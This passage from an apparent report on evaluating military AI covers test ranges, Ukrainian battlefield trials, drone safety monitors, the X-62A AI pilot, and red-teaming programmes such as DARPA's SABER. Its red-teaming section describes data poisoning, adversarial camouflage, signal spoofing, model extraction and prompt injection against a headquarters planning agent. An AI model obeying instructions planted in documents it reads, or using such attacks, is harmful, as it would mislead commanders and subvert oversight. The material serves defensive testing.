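Targets are also in short supply. To represent enemy air defences, DOT&E asks for movable shells with the right reflectivity, coatings, camouflage and decoys. These would suit the drone's recognition model much better than plywood. A year earlier, DOT&E had said the Pentagon lacked the numbers and types of stand-in targets needed for realistic tests. More equipment will not be enough without people who can turn the recordings into findings. DOT&E says that measuring the performance and risk of AI takes expertise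 in software integration and data analysis.

### Fixed ranges, kits and exercises

Four kinds of place can supply these records, and each gives up something that another provides.

| | Measures best | Cost and capacity | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | Positions, signals, weapon effects | Expensive; limited by airspace, targets and safety staff | The service that runs the range | Other terrain; an enemy with new ideas |
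| Portable kit | Performance where a unit trains or operates | Cheaper per site; needs trained people to travel or live with units | Testers or the unit | Complex threats; large safety areas |
| Distributed exercise | Coordination, delays, effects on a mission | Thousands of people; few repeats | The exercise commander | Clear causes; rare failures |
| War zone | A real enemy's jamming and deception | Fast to enter; places depend on fighting units | The host country and its units | True positions; controlled comparisons |

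A fixed range offers the most control, but its equipment takes years to replace. For example, DOT&E says two ships that carry tracking instruments for missile tests are nearing the end of their service lives. Congress provided $530 million in fiscal year 2025 for one replacement ship, part of its radar, and part of a second replacement. The Pentagon expects the first to be fully working in fiscal 2030 and the second a year later. AI software will go through many versions in that time. DOT&E also says that American weapons and the threats to them need far more airspace than the ranges have, and it wants help negotiating for more with the Federal Aviation Administration and industry.

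The small drone doesn't need a missile corridor, so a portable kit suits it. The kit might hold satellite trackers for the target vehicles, a radio recorder, a reference camera and a box that copies the drone's logs. Testers could take the kit to farmland like that in the mission envelope. For the planning agent, most of the kit would be software. According to DefenseScoop, the main parts of the test harness that US agencies requested in March 2026 are a connection to the model, an engine that runs the tests, a scoring system, a reporting layer and continuous monitoring.

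Kits would also help units that have to test an update during a war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in Washington in 2025 that AI updates may arrive within hours or days. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he doubted that each one could go back to a central facility "in the heat of war". He suggested qualifying people in each unit to test AI, perhaps with a patch like the ones weapons school graduates wear. This testing would be less independent, because a unit that urgently wants the update would be judging it.

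The planning agent needs to be tested in an exercise, because its worst faults may appear only when several headquarters work at once. DOT&E supports the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability, a programme that links ranges over a network and can extend to exercises held elsewhere. Such a network can combine live units with recorded and simulated ones. If two brigades' agents claimed the same bridge, testers could measure how long the staffs took to notice.

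Exercises give very few repeats, however. If a corps holds three a year and each counts as one trial of the agent, the 299 trials needed to claim 99% reliability would take about a century. Smaller tasks within an exercise add data, but tasks that share a map, a staff and a scenario are not independent. The commander is there to train soldiers and won't repeat a brigade's river crossing because the logging failed. Exercises are therefore a good way to find faults, but they provide too little data to show that those faults are rare.

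### Testing in Ukraine

Testing in a country at war can expose a system to an enemy who is trying to defeat it. On 17 July 2025 Brave1, a defence technology incubator supported by the Ukrainian government, opened a programme called Test in Ukraine. Desmarais (2025) reports that foreign companies could hand over prototypes, including drones, naval drones and electronic warfare systems, for battlefield trials and receive detailed reports.

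Demand was strong from the start. Brave1 had 45 foreign applications by 11 August (Kohanets, *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones*, 2025). By May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied and dozens of systems were in testing (UNN, *Western arms manufacturers are lining up to test their technologies*). In July Airbus Defence and Space signed a memorandum with Brave1 to test its technologies in Ukraine (РБК-Україна, *Airbus тестуватиме свої технології в Україні*, 2026). Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, says companies don't wait months for permits. He has a programme to promote, but a country under attack is unlikely to be slower to approve tests than a peacetime range.

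According to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, a company can run its own trial, with direct access to field conditions and frontline users, or have Brave1 run the trial and send back performance analysis and user comments. The German manufacturer Diehl was the first foreign company to hold a field trial, which tested an uncrewed ground vehicle. For a foreign defence ministry deciding whether to buy, a Brave1 report is better evidence than a company's account of its own trial. The ministry should still ask for the raw logs, since Brave1 wants to keep attracting companies and so has a reason to report favourably.

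NATO has also provided funding through its UNITE – Brave NATO programme, which NATO (2025) describes as its first joint effort with Ukraine to scale up tested technology. The programme's first competition offered €10 million in grants to teams of allied and Ukrainian companies working on air defence, protection against drones and secure frontline communications.

Combat evidence is limited because nobody assigns the conditions in which each system is used. Suppose two guidance modules, A and B, are each used in 100 attacks, but most of the A modules happen to go to units in a quiet sector.

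| | Module A | Module B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits under light jamming | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Hits under heavy jamming | 4 of 20 (20%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| All hits | 60 of 100 (60%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

B is better under both light and heavy jamming, but A has the better total because a larger share of its flights faced light jamming. A ministry that saw only the totals would buy the wrong module. Recording the jamming on each flight would reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to send radio recorders to the front. When the situation allows, units could also choose the module for each flight at random, so that both modules face similar conditions on average.

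Missing records cause a subtler error. When a drone loses its link over enemy lines, its onboard log is usually lost too, so complete data comes disproportionately from flights that went well. True positions are also missing, as they are for other combat footage. And while a false alarm on a range harms no one, an unproven recognition model used in a war can contribute to an attack on a bus with people in it.

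A controlled trial near the front, with the country's own targets and experienced crews, avoids some of this. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 held a large trial of drones that steer themselves onto moving ground targets in the last part of the flight. The ministry wanted to buy the most effective versions as fast as possible, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026). If every drone in such a trial faces the same vehicles, speeds and jamming, the ranking is far more informative than combat totals.

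### Keeping an autonomous vehicle inside the range

The workshop's first objection was safety, which the Department of Defense agrees is difficult. Its guidebook says that proving a system safe means proving that hazards do not exist. Removing the operator moves responsibility for safety to designers, developers and testers, who may have to start live trials before anyone understands all the risks. The guidebook also warns against "fly-fix-fly", which means waiting for a safety failure before correcting its cause.

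The outermost layer of range safety for an autonomous vehicle can be a physical boundary with no unprotected people or property inside it. The next layer can be a termination system, which for a drone can cut the motors. This system should have its own radio link and power supply so that it still works if something disables the vehicle's main computer.

The innermost layer is run-time assurance. A monitor repeatedly compares the vehicle's position, speed and condition with fixed limits. If the AI is about to cross a limit, a simpler controller takes over and flies the vehicle to a safe place. Engineers can check that controller thoroughly because they wrote its rules and its task is simple. After a takeover, testers can often restart the AI and continue the test, whereas they usually lose the drone after a termination.

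This comes close to replacing the human operator assumed in range rules. The monitor also works with any AI that is compatible with its interfaces, so a range could own one and use it on many companies' vehicles.

#### How much room the layers need

Each layer needs space to work. A drone flying at speed v travels vt during a delay of t seconds. If it then brakes at a steady rate a, it covers another v²/2a. If the termination system cuts its motors at height h instead, it falls for √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and keeps moving forward as it falls. The two distances are

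braking distance = vt + v²/2a

falling distance = vt + v√(2h/g)

These figures are for a half-second delay, braking at 4 metres per second squared, still air and no drag. The termination line has to lie one falling distance inside the site's edge, and the run-time limit one braking distance inside that line. The last column shows how much of a site one kilometre square remains for the test.

| Height and speed | Falling distance | Braking distance | Area left for the test |
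|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, 20 m/s | 100 m | 60 m | 46% |
| 400 m, 20 m/s | 191 m | 60 m | 25% |
| 400 m, 40 m/s | 381 m | 220 m | None |

Drag would shorten these falls and a following wind could lengthen them. A winged drone can't brake in the air and has to turn, so its figures in the second column would be different. Even so, the table shows why a portable kit can't turn every field into a range. At 400 metres, the top of the running example's envelope, safety margins take up three quarters of the site for a drone flying at a moderate 20 metres a second.

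#### What a takeover counts as

Suppose the drone makes 200 flights, the backup controller takes over in 12 of them, and it recovers the drone each time. Testers could then say with 95% confidence only that the recovery rate is at least about 78%. If they triggered takeovers on purpose, 299 successes in a row would raise that figure to 99%. If the AI reaches a limit in 6% of flights and the backup fails in at most 1% of takeovers, the drone would go unrecovered in at most about six flights in 10,000, and the termination system would remain as a further safeguard. The deliberate takeovers must start from the awkward positions the AI gets into, because recovery from level flight is little evidence that the backup can recover from a steep dive.

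Testers should report the 12 takeovers as well as the clean safety record. If the fielded drone won't carry the monitor, that record is for a different system from the one units will use.

According to the guidebook, the limits are hard to define. Distance from a fence is easy to write down, but a safe combination of speed, height, bank angle, battery charge and distance from other aircraft is not. The monitor also uses computing power and needs testing itself. In a test with satellite jamming, a monitor that gets its position from satellites will lose it at the same moment as the AI, so the range needs its own radar or cameras to follow the drone. Geometric limits also can't detect when the AI has labelled a bus as a tank, so an armed trial needs a separate lock that allows firing only at approved targets in an approved area.

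### An AI pilot in a real jet

After its dogfighting AI won in simulation, DARPA moved to real flight in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. An experienced test pilot sat in the aircraft and could switch off the AI, take control and land.

The pilots used that power early. Wallin said at the launch of his CNAS report that the manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation led pilots to stop the test "right from the beginning". A close, high-speed pass that is harmless in simulation can endanger a pilot in a real aircraft.

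When a safety pilot stops a trial early, the result is hard to score. Suppose an AI flies a jet in 40 practice fights, the safety pilot stops 16, and the AI wins 18 of the 24 that finish, or 75%. Its win rate across all 40 would be 45% (18 of 40) if it would have lost every stopped fight, and 85% (34 of 40) if it would have won them all. Leaving out the stopped fights assumes that they resembled the others, which is unlikely when the pilot stopped them because of the AI's boldest moves.

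Testers can narrow that gap by recording why the pilot intervened. They can also load the aircraft's position and speed at the moment of the stop into a simulator and let the AI continue. If the AI would have broken a fixed rule, such as the minimum distance between aircraft, the pilot prevented a violation. If it would have stayed within every rule, the manoeuvre may have been safe but unfamiliar. This replay relies on a simulator that had already made the AI look better than it was, so it is more useful for classifying the stops than for determining who would have won.

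DARPA said in 2024 that the X-62A had flown dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, and that the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the AI during them. Over 21 test flights, the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights were therefore not 21 trials of one system, and the lack of shutoffs in the last fights is evidence mainly about the last versions. Pilots may also have grown used to the software's style. A log of the AI's decisions, with each pilot's reason for stepping in or holding back, would distinguish a safer AI from a more tolerant pilot.

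Wallin concluded that operators should join during development, long before operational testing. For the X-62A, a few hours with test pilots in the simulator might have revealed which manoeuvres they would refuse to accept.

### One national range or a network of sites

The choice between one AI range and many connected sites dates back several years. In 2021 a National Academies study of the Pentagon's ranges argued that future combat would link sensors and weapons across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and that testing would have to do the same. A Pentagon study then looked for gaps in a "National AI Test and Evaluation Infrastructure Capability", which could describe either a single range or a network of sites.

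The National Academies' 2023 study of the Air Force found that the problem was partly one of command. Nobody below the department's Secretary and the two service chiefs had the authority to change AI testing across the department. In 2022 the Air Force had added the job of chief of AI testing to the duties of the commander of its 96th Operations Group, who lacked the necessary authority. The study recommended a senior "champion" with money and authority. It cited an earlier success, when the Air Force put one general in charge of experimentation and a lasting organisation grew out of it. Federal News Network reported that the study's members thought federal agencies shared the difficulty of assessing AI, which gives some support to a solution wider than one service.

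The National Academies concluded that AI testing needs much closer technical work among designers, testers and users. The Department of Defense issued similar guidance in February 2025. It advised developmental testers to inform the people planning how a system will be used, as well as those building it, and to examine early on how far users trust it.

A single national range could bring together good targets, emitters and people who understand both weapons and machine learning, all of which are scarce. Its safety staff would be used to autonomous vehicles because they would approve them every week. But tests at a desert range would mostly support claims about performance in deserts, every programme would wait in the same queue, and developers would gradually learn the site's roads, targets and usual hiding places.

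A network of ranges could include farmland, snow, coast and towns, which helps meet the requirement that tests match the mission envelope. It also lets units test near where they train. However, results from different sites can be hard to compare. If one site measures a tank's position to within a metre and another to within ten, the same drone can earn two different scores. DOT&E has asked for position and vehicle data to be collected in the same way regardless of range, platform or weapon, which is what a network needs most.

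The network looks better for the drone and for most small autonomous vehicles, provided that common instruments and a common run-time monitor are in place first. High-powered jammers, lasers and large armed vehicles will still need a few specialised sites. The planning agent also needs a network, because the headquarters it serves are in different places.

To check that two sites agree, testers could fly the same drone against the same vehicles at both, but they would need about 200 independent encounters at each site to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% of tanks found. Comparing the instruments directly would take far less work. A team could carry one well-calibrated tracker and one radio recorder from site to site, run them beside the local equipment for a day, and correct the differences before anyone compares the drones.

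## Red-team exercises

In red-teaming, people or software play the adversary and try to make a system fail. Testers use it because a target vehicle on a range does nothing to fool a drone, whereas an enemy crew will look for whatever makes the drone miss and keep using anything that works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The US National Security Agency (NSA) took up red-teaming for computer security in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew of it when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but many AI developers now use it.

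### Searching and sampling

In most of the trials described so far, testers draw encounters at random from the mission envelope and estimate how often the drone misses a tank. A red team instead searches for ways to make the system fail. It tries whatever looks most promising, drops attacks that don't work and builds on those that do, so its success rate depends on the team's choices as well as on the system.

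Suppose a team makes 200 attempts to hide a tank from the drone, and 50 succeed. The team may have failed 150 times before it found an arrangement of panels that worked every time, so the 25% success rate does not measure an enemy's chance of hiding a tank.

The search shows that a weakness exists. Testers can then estimate how often the method works by fixing it and repeating it in, say, 100 encounters drawn from across the envelope. If the panels hide the tank in 80 of them, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Testers should report that figure separately from the drone's ordinary score, because a model that finds 95% of ordinary tanks will find only about 20% once every enemy crew has the panels, however rare the panels were in the original sample.

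### The procedure

An exercise starts with a named adversary and a goal, which determines what counts as success. The organisers then set the red team's level of access to the system. In white-box testing the team sees all of the system's internals, in gray-box testing it sees some of them, and in black-box testing it sees only inputs and outputs. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds a hidden-box level, presumably for attackers who cannot query the system.

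The organisers also set limits on time, money, staff and attempts, because a red team's failure to break a system means little if the team had only one afternoon. The team then chooses its attack surfaces, the places where an adversary could interfere. During the run, it logs every attempt, including failures, because both are needed to calculate a success rate.

| Step | Drone | Headquarters planning agent |
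|---|---|---|
| Adversary and goal | An armoured unit that wants to cross farmland unreported | An intelligence service that wants the brigade to use a weak bridge |
| Access | Has watched the drone fly and captured one | Can get documents into the report stream but cannot log in |
| Budget | Four people, two weeks, $20,000 | Two people, one week, 500 attempts |
| Attack surfaces | The tank's appearance; the video link | Scouts' reports; the agent's stored memory |
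| A success | The operator does not report a tank that was in view | The plan handed to the officer uses the weak bridge |
| A minor finding | A box flickers for half a second | The agent adds an irrelevant paragraph |
| A severe finding | A cheap covering hides any tank | The agent sends the plan outside the headquarters |

People who know the mission should grade the severity of each fault, because a machine-learning engineer may not know which errors a military staff would catch anyway. Engineers then repair the worst faults, and the red team attacks again. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the exercise is merely a performance unless organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not created a new problem.

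### Classes of attack

Much academic work on attacking AI concentrates on the model, but an adversary can also attack other parts of the system. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identifies eight points of attack on a typical battlefield system. They run from the surroundings in which sensors collect training data, through the databases and the training process, to the model in use. Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages SABER, DARPA's programme for red-teaming military AI.

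In data poisoning, an adversary gets altered or mislabelled examples into a model's training data. The model may perform normally until a particular cue appears, so a good score on a held-out test set is weak evidence against poisoning. The adversary may not need to break into a database, because an enemy who knows that an army trains models on combat footage can stage scenes for its cameras. Testers can look for poisoning by recording where each batch of data came from and comparing models trained with and without a suspect batch.

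Deceptive physical objects include decoys, camouflage and patterns designed to mislead a model, some of which would not mislead a person. They have to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, but a laboratory demonstration may test few of these conditions. They may also have to fool several sensors at once. If a covering defeats the camera in 60% of encounters and the thermal sensor in 30%, and these outcomes are independent, it defeats both in 18%.

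An adversary can also jam a signal or send a false one. Jamming the drone's video link leaves the operator with a blank or broken picture, which serves as a warning. A false satellite position may give no warning, and the drone will then report a real tank in the wrong place. Testers should therefore record whether anyone noticed the attack as well as whether it worked.

The planning agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an adversary hides instructions in material the agent reads. A language model receives both its orders and the documents it reads as text, so it may treat a sentence in a scout's report as a command from the staff. The adversary can do this without access to the headquarters network if one of its documents reaches the agent by an ordinary route.

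Finally, an adversary can query a model repeatedly to learn how it works or to build a copy. This does no immediate harm, but the adversary can then practise attacks on the copy in private. An exercise that allows only black-box access may therefore underestimate what a patient adversary could do.

It is uncertain how well most of this works in battle. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate the model, but most later tests took place under "relatively pristine control". The page says the risks to fielded systems remain "largely unknown". Smoke, dust and vibration could spoil a delicate attack but also make a crude one harder to notice.

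### What to measure

#### From a fooled model to a damaged mission

Red teams should report how much effort an attack took along with its success rate, which differs from one stage of the system to the next. Suppose the red team plants a hostile instruction in the planning agent's documents in 100 runs, and the agent obeys in 30. A software gate blocks 20 of the resulting actions, and officers notice eight of the other ten, so two bad plans reach the commander. The attack succeeded 30% of the time against the model and 2% of the time against the headquarters. Engineers need the first figure to improve the agent, and the official deciding whether to field it needs both.

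A 2% chance sounds tolerable until the adversary repeats the attack. If p is the chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

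An adversary who can plant 100 documents thus has an 87% chance of getting at least one bad plan to the commander.

Detection can greatly reduce the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. Suppose each attempt still has a 2% chance of success, but also a 10% chance that the defenders notice and shut the adversary out first. The chance of ever succeeding is then at most 2 in 12, or about 17%, however many attempts the adversary had planned. Time to detection is therefore worth measuring even when an attack fails. Red teams that want to know what a careful enemy could do should run some attacks stealthily and others openly, and compare how long each lasts.

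Engineers can use the attacker's costs to help decide which weaknesses to fix first. A $200 covering that hides a tank one time in five costs the enemy about $1,000 per hidden tank. A $20,000 device that works half the time costs $40,000 per success if the enemy can use it only once. The covering is the more urgent problem despite its lower success rate, because an army could afford one for every vehicle.

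#### When every attack fails

The arithmetic of zero-failure tests applies to failed attacks too. After 100 independent attempts without a success, the largest chance per attempt that is still consistent with the record at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

or about 3%. An adversary with that chance who also made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with 95% probability. To show with 95% confidence that an adversary has at most a 5% chance of success in 100 attempts, the team would need 5,841 attempts without a success. Software might manage that against the planning agent, but a crew with a tank and a trailer of panels could not.

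The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. A good attacker learns from each failure. If the chance of success is 2% for each of the first 50 attempts and 5% for each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success is 97%, compared with 87% if the rate stays at 2%. But 100 slight rewordings of one failed instruction may amount to little more than a single attempt, in which case the 3% limit is too low.

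Both the 3% and the 87% describe repeated attempts of one kind, under the same rules, so they don't cover attacks that nobody tried. A hundred failures to slip instructions into scouts' reports are no evidence about whether tampering with the agent's map database would work. Testers can't fix this by choosing attacks at random, as they do with weather or light, because nobody has a complete list of attacks to draw from.

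A team can at least report its coverage. Bastian's eight points of attack and DARPA's four levels of access make a grid of 32 cells, and the team should mark any that are impossible. If it spreads 100 attempts evenly, each cell gets about three. Even if all three fail, the true success rate in that cell could be up to 63% at 95% confidence, so a broad exercise gives little assurance about any one attack. Concentrating the attempts on a few cells leaves most of the grid untested. Most programmes will want to test every feasible cell briefly, then spend longer on the few where a successful attack would do the most damage.

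#### Whether repairs hold

After a repair, the red team should first repeat the attack that worked, then look for variations with the same budget it had originally. If the old wording now succeeds in none of 100 runs but a new wording succeeds in 25, engineers have blocked a phrase and left the weakness in place. Testers also need to rerun the ordinary tests, because an agent that ignores every sentence resembling an order would resist hostile instructions but might also ignore a commander's intent quoted in a report.

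### The crowdsourced pilots

The Pentagon's chief AI office, then called CDAO, tried opening red-teaming to large groups through its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme. A first exercise in spring 2024 offered a financial bounty, according to *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, OrangeSlices AI's copy of the Pentagon's announcement.

The office announced the results of a larger pilot in January 2025. It had worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, to test language models for two possible uses in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts volunteered, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025). They wrote fictional cases to protect patients'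 privacy and tried them on three popular models, whose names the organisers concealed to prevent bias. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, some of them related to patients' demographics.

The total comes to about four findings per person, but it is hard to interpret because the announcement omits the number of attempts, the severity of the findings and the number of duplicates. A Pentagon spokesperson would not say much more about the findings. If 100 people noticed the same fault, the 800 findings would include far fewer distinct problems. Participants were also told to imitate real work, such as summarising a record, so the pilot was partly a trial by expert users, who are good at noticing dangerous medical advice but may not consider how an enemy would attack the system.

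The exercise's lasting value depends on how its findings are used. The office planned to turn them into benchmark datasets for judging future products, and said it was producing a playbook for other parts of the Pentagon to run similar exercises. It is not publicly clear whether they have used either. Benchmarks made this way would also need to be sealed.

Civilian exercises suggest that open contests can also help recruit red-teamers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes a contest that Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in autumn 2024. It was open to any adult resident of the United States and enrolled 457 people, who tried to make three language models break rules in harmless settings, such as giving away the plots of films. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise against office software from four companies.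 A military could use unclassified contests to find talented attackers, then seek clearances for the best.

Crowds are much less suited to attacking a classified drone. When a bidder asked DARPA about using a distributed team for SABER, the agency replied that the red-teaming would happen on site, "making distributed operations tough".

### SABER

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is the Pentagon's most detailed public plan for red-teaming AI in the field. When DARPA began seeking proposals in March 2025, Bastian told potential bidders that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. He wanted an AI equivalent of the Pentagon's established test phases for attacking a system's cyber defences.

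Under the plan, one red team of companies and government specialists will combine physical deception, attacks on models, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. A blue team will supply working systems that could enter service within one to three years. The first target is an uncrewed ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain, and the second is a small drone with rotors that continues its mission when jamming cuts its link to the operator.

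The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, each system gets nine months, with experiments of at least seven days at the end of months one, three, six and nine. DARPA plans to vary how much the red team knows about the target and how stealthily it attacks. It also plans to attack the supply of training data, though it does not guarantee that a blue team will retrain its model on the corrupted data.

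An attack counts only if it harms the AI. For example, the red team may use a cyber intrusion to feed false images to the ground vehicle's vision software, but disabling the radio network would not count. This rule prevents the team from winning by ordinary means and learning nothing about the AI. A real enemy would not be bound by it, so a commander still needs a conventional cyber test as well.

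#### The score

Bastian proposes to score the red team's effectiveness, R, as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range. The three weights, θ, add to one. Smaller values of P, T and C mean a more damaging, quicker and cheaper attack, and so a higher score.

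Suppose the ground vehicle averages 5 metres a second normally and 3 under attack, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2. The programme's targets for the second, third and fourth experiments are increases in R of 10%, 20% and 40% over the first. The team could meet the 40% target, an R of 2.8, by reducing T to 0.25 and C to 0.22 without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be a real achievement, but it isn't the same as stopping the vehicle, so the results should list damage, time and cost separately.

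Bastian also suggests 1/R as a proxy for the security risk to the system. Since 1/R falls as attacks improve, a low value would have to mean a high risk. For the drone, the slides pair its ordinary success rate with its failure rate under attack. If that failure rate were put directly into the formula, a higher rate would lower the attackers' score, so DARPA presumably intends to use the success rate under attack.

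A bigger difficulty is that some of any improvement could come from practice on the same vehicle rather than from SABER's tools and procedures. SABER's hypothesis is that a team with these tools and procedures will assess systems better than a team without them, but the published targets compare the team with its own first experiment. That experiment comes one month into each exercise, and DARPA expected little or no capability at that point. A second team with equal practice but without the new tools would make the comparison much stronger.

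#### Present status

BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness SABER* lists a contract of about $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, dated 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems the same month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

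If the 24 months began with the February awards, the ground vehicle exercise would end around February 2027 and the drone exercise around November 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. The results will cover one ground vehicle and one drone. These differ usefully in viewpoint, sensors and movement, but they are a small sample for drawing conclusions about all battlefield AI.

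They will also provide no direct evidence about the planning agent, because SABER covers models that classify or detect things and excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that industry was already working on generative models while neglecting the older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. That was a sensible division of work for 2025. But the Pentagon has since announced Agent Network, and a company's tests of its own language model will not show what happens when a hostile document reaches a brigade staff.

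### Does red-teaming prove anything?

Majumdar and colleagues criticise the field for not agreeing on what an AI red team should examine, how it should organise its work or how to judge the results. Many exercises look only at the model and ignore the system around it. These gaps allow an organisation to hold an exercise mainly for show.

One red team might get a month and full access to a drone's software and find twelve ways to hide a tank from it, while another gets two days and no access and finds none. A programme manager under pressure to field the drone could truthfully say that it had been red-teamed and cite the second exercise. A standard report stating each team's access, its budget and the attacks it did not try would make this much harder.

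In 2012 the DoD Office of Inspector General found a related problem with the Pentagon's own cyber red teams. The teams did not report their results effectively, and the organisations they tested did not effectively correct or track the weaknesses. That audit is old and concerned ordinary computer networks, but nothing about AI makes it more likely that someone will act on a report. SABER's red team will share feedback, but the programme leaves it to others to strengthen the systems the team attacks.

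Majumdar and colleagues want to keep red-teaming but make it part of a wider effort to manage risk, with defenders working beside the attackers from the first idea for a system until its retirement. At the start, the team would question whether the job needs AI at all and what the system must never do. For the planning agent, someone might ask why it needs permission to write to its own long-term memory. Removing that permission takes almost no work while the system is still being designed, but if a red team discovers the danger a week before fielding, the system may have to be redesigned.

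The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends red-teaming systems before deployment to fill gaps in the Pentagon's benchmarks. Testers can turn each successful attack into a fixed test for later versions, perhaps in a shared tool such as the Defense Innovation Unit's planned test harness. The red team can then spend its time on new attacks.

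Placing a red-team exercise inside a larger programme addresses the criticism that such exercises are for show better than the criticism that they are inconsistent. It gives someone a reason to act on the findings, but two teams can still reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. Taxonomies of attacks help a little, because teams can at least use the same names. Full standardisation would be a mistake, because a team that follows a fixed list of attacks is no longer searching for new weaknesses. Every exercise can use the same rules, records and grading while the team remains free to choose its attacks.

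### Choosing the attackers

The same exercise can give different results depending on who runs it.

| Team | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: the military programme's own staff | Knows the mission and can start early | Shares the designers' assumptions and their wish to field the system | Throughout development |
| Vendor: the company that built the AI | Has full access and can repair faults quickly | Has a commercial interest in a good result | On each new version, before delivery |
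| Independent: a separate government or outside team | Can deliver bad news and brings fresh ideas | Scarce; needs clearances and contractual access | Before fielding and after major changes |
| Automated: software or an AI agent | Can make thousands of attempts and repeat them exactly | Tends to search where its designers pointed it | After every update |

Kennedy and colleagues report criticisms that in-house teams may know too much about the product to test it blind, rely on the developer's own categories of harm, and have members who are too alike. Replacing them with outsiders is difficult because most people able to attack advanced models at scale work for AI companies. Kennedy and colleagues favour public exercises, which several of them help to run through Humane Intelligence.

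Using two teams also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose an internal team finds 20 weaknesses in the drone and an independent team finds 15, five of which are on both lists. The independent team rediscovered a quarter of the internal team's findings. If it also found a quarter of all the weaknesses, there are about 60 in total. The two teams found 30 between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. If all 15 had been on the internal team's list, the programme would have some reason to think the search was nearly complete, at least for attacks these two teams could imagine.

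Automated attackers are becoming cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving the Zero Energy cyber range, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. SABER also aims to partly automate red-teaming in the long term, with an AI agent that studies a system's design and recommends which attacks to try. Such software needs a properly isolated range, as the UK AI Security Institute's July incident showed, and it cannot easily replace crews who do physical work such as hanging panels on a tank. People also need to check its successes, because a program rewarded for fooling a model may find failures that could never occur outside a simulator.

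### Staffing and section 1507

A red team for the drone needs expertise in machine learning, radio signals, computer intrusion and armoured vehicles. Few people know all four, so DARPA told bidders they could offer one specialism and planned to assemble the team itself. Participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance, which excludes many academic researchers.

The Pentagon's existing cyber red teams are the natural starting point for red-teaming military AI, but there were too few of them even before AI added to their work. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* report for fiscal year 2017 described a continuing shortfall of certified teams able to portray realistic threats. The NSA accredits these teams, and the inspector general counted ten in September 2019. The teams would also need new skills to attack a recognition model. Bastian said in 2025 that no Pentagon organisation had proper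 guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that they had no testing ground for combining physical, cyber and digital attacks.

Congress has tried to keep the existing teams in place. Section 1507 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 limits the Pentagon's freedom to eliminate certain cyber assessment groups and red teams that support operational testing. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the final bill, *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025), the limit covers NSA-certified capabilities and extends to merging or reducing them. The Secretary of Defense must first send Congress a certification that analyses the cost and the effects on staff, operations and the use of intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) confirms that the enacted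 law requires such a certification.

Until 30 September 2027, Section 904 bars the Pentagon from closing, merging, transferring or weakening several testing programmes, including its Cyber Assessment Program, unless the Secretary sends Congress a detailed justification and waits 30 days. Both sections came after the May 2025 cuts to the operational test office.

These rules make cuts slower and more visible but do not forbid them. As the two summaries describe them, the rules also do not require the Pentagon to hire anyone. Section 1507 offers little to AI red teams as such. A cyber team that learns to attack AI keeps its protection, but a new team of machine-learning specialists would presumably have none until the NSA certified it. Section 1512 of the same act requires a security policy for AI, but someone still has to test it by carrying out attacks.

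## Testing operators and AI together

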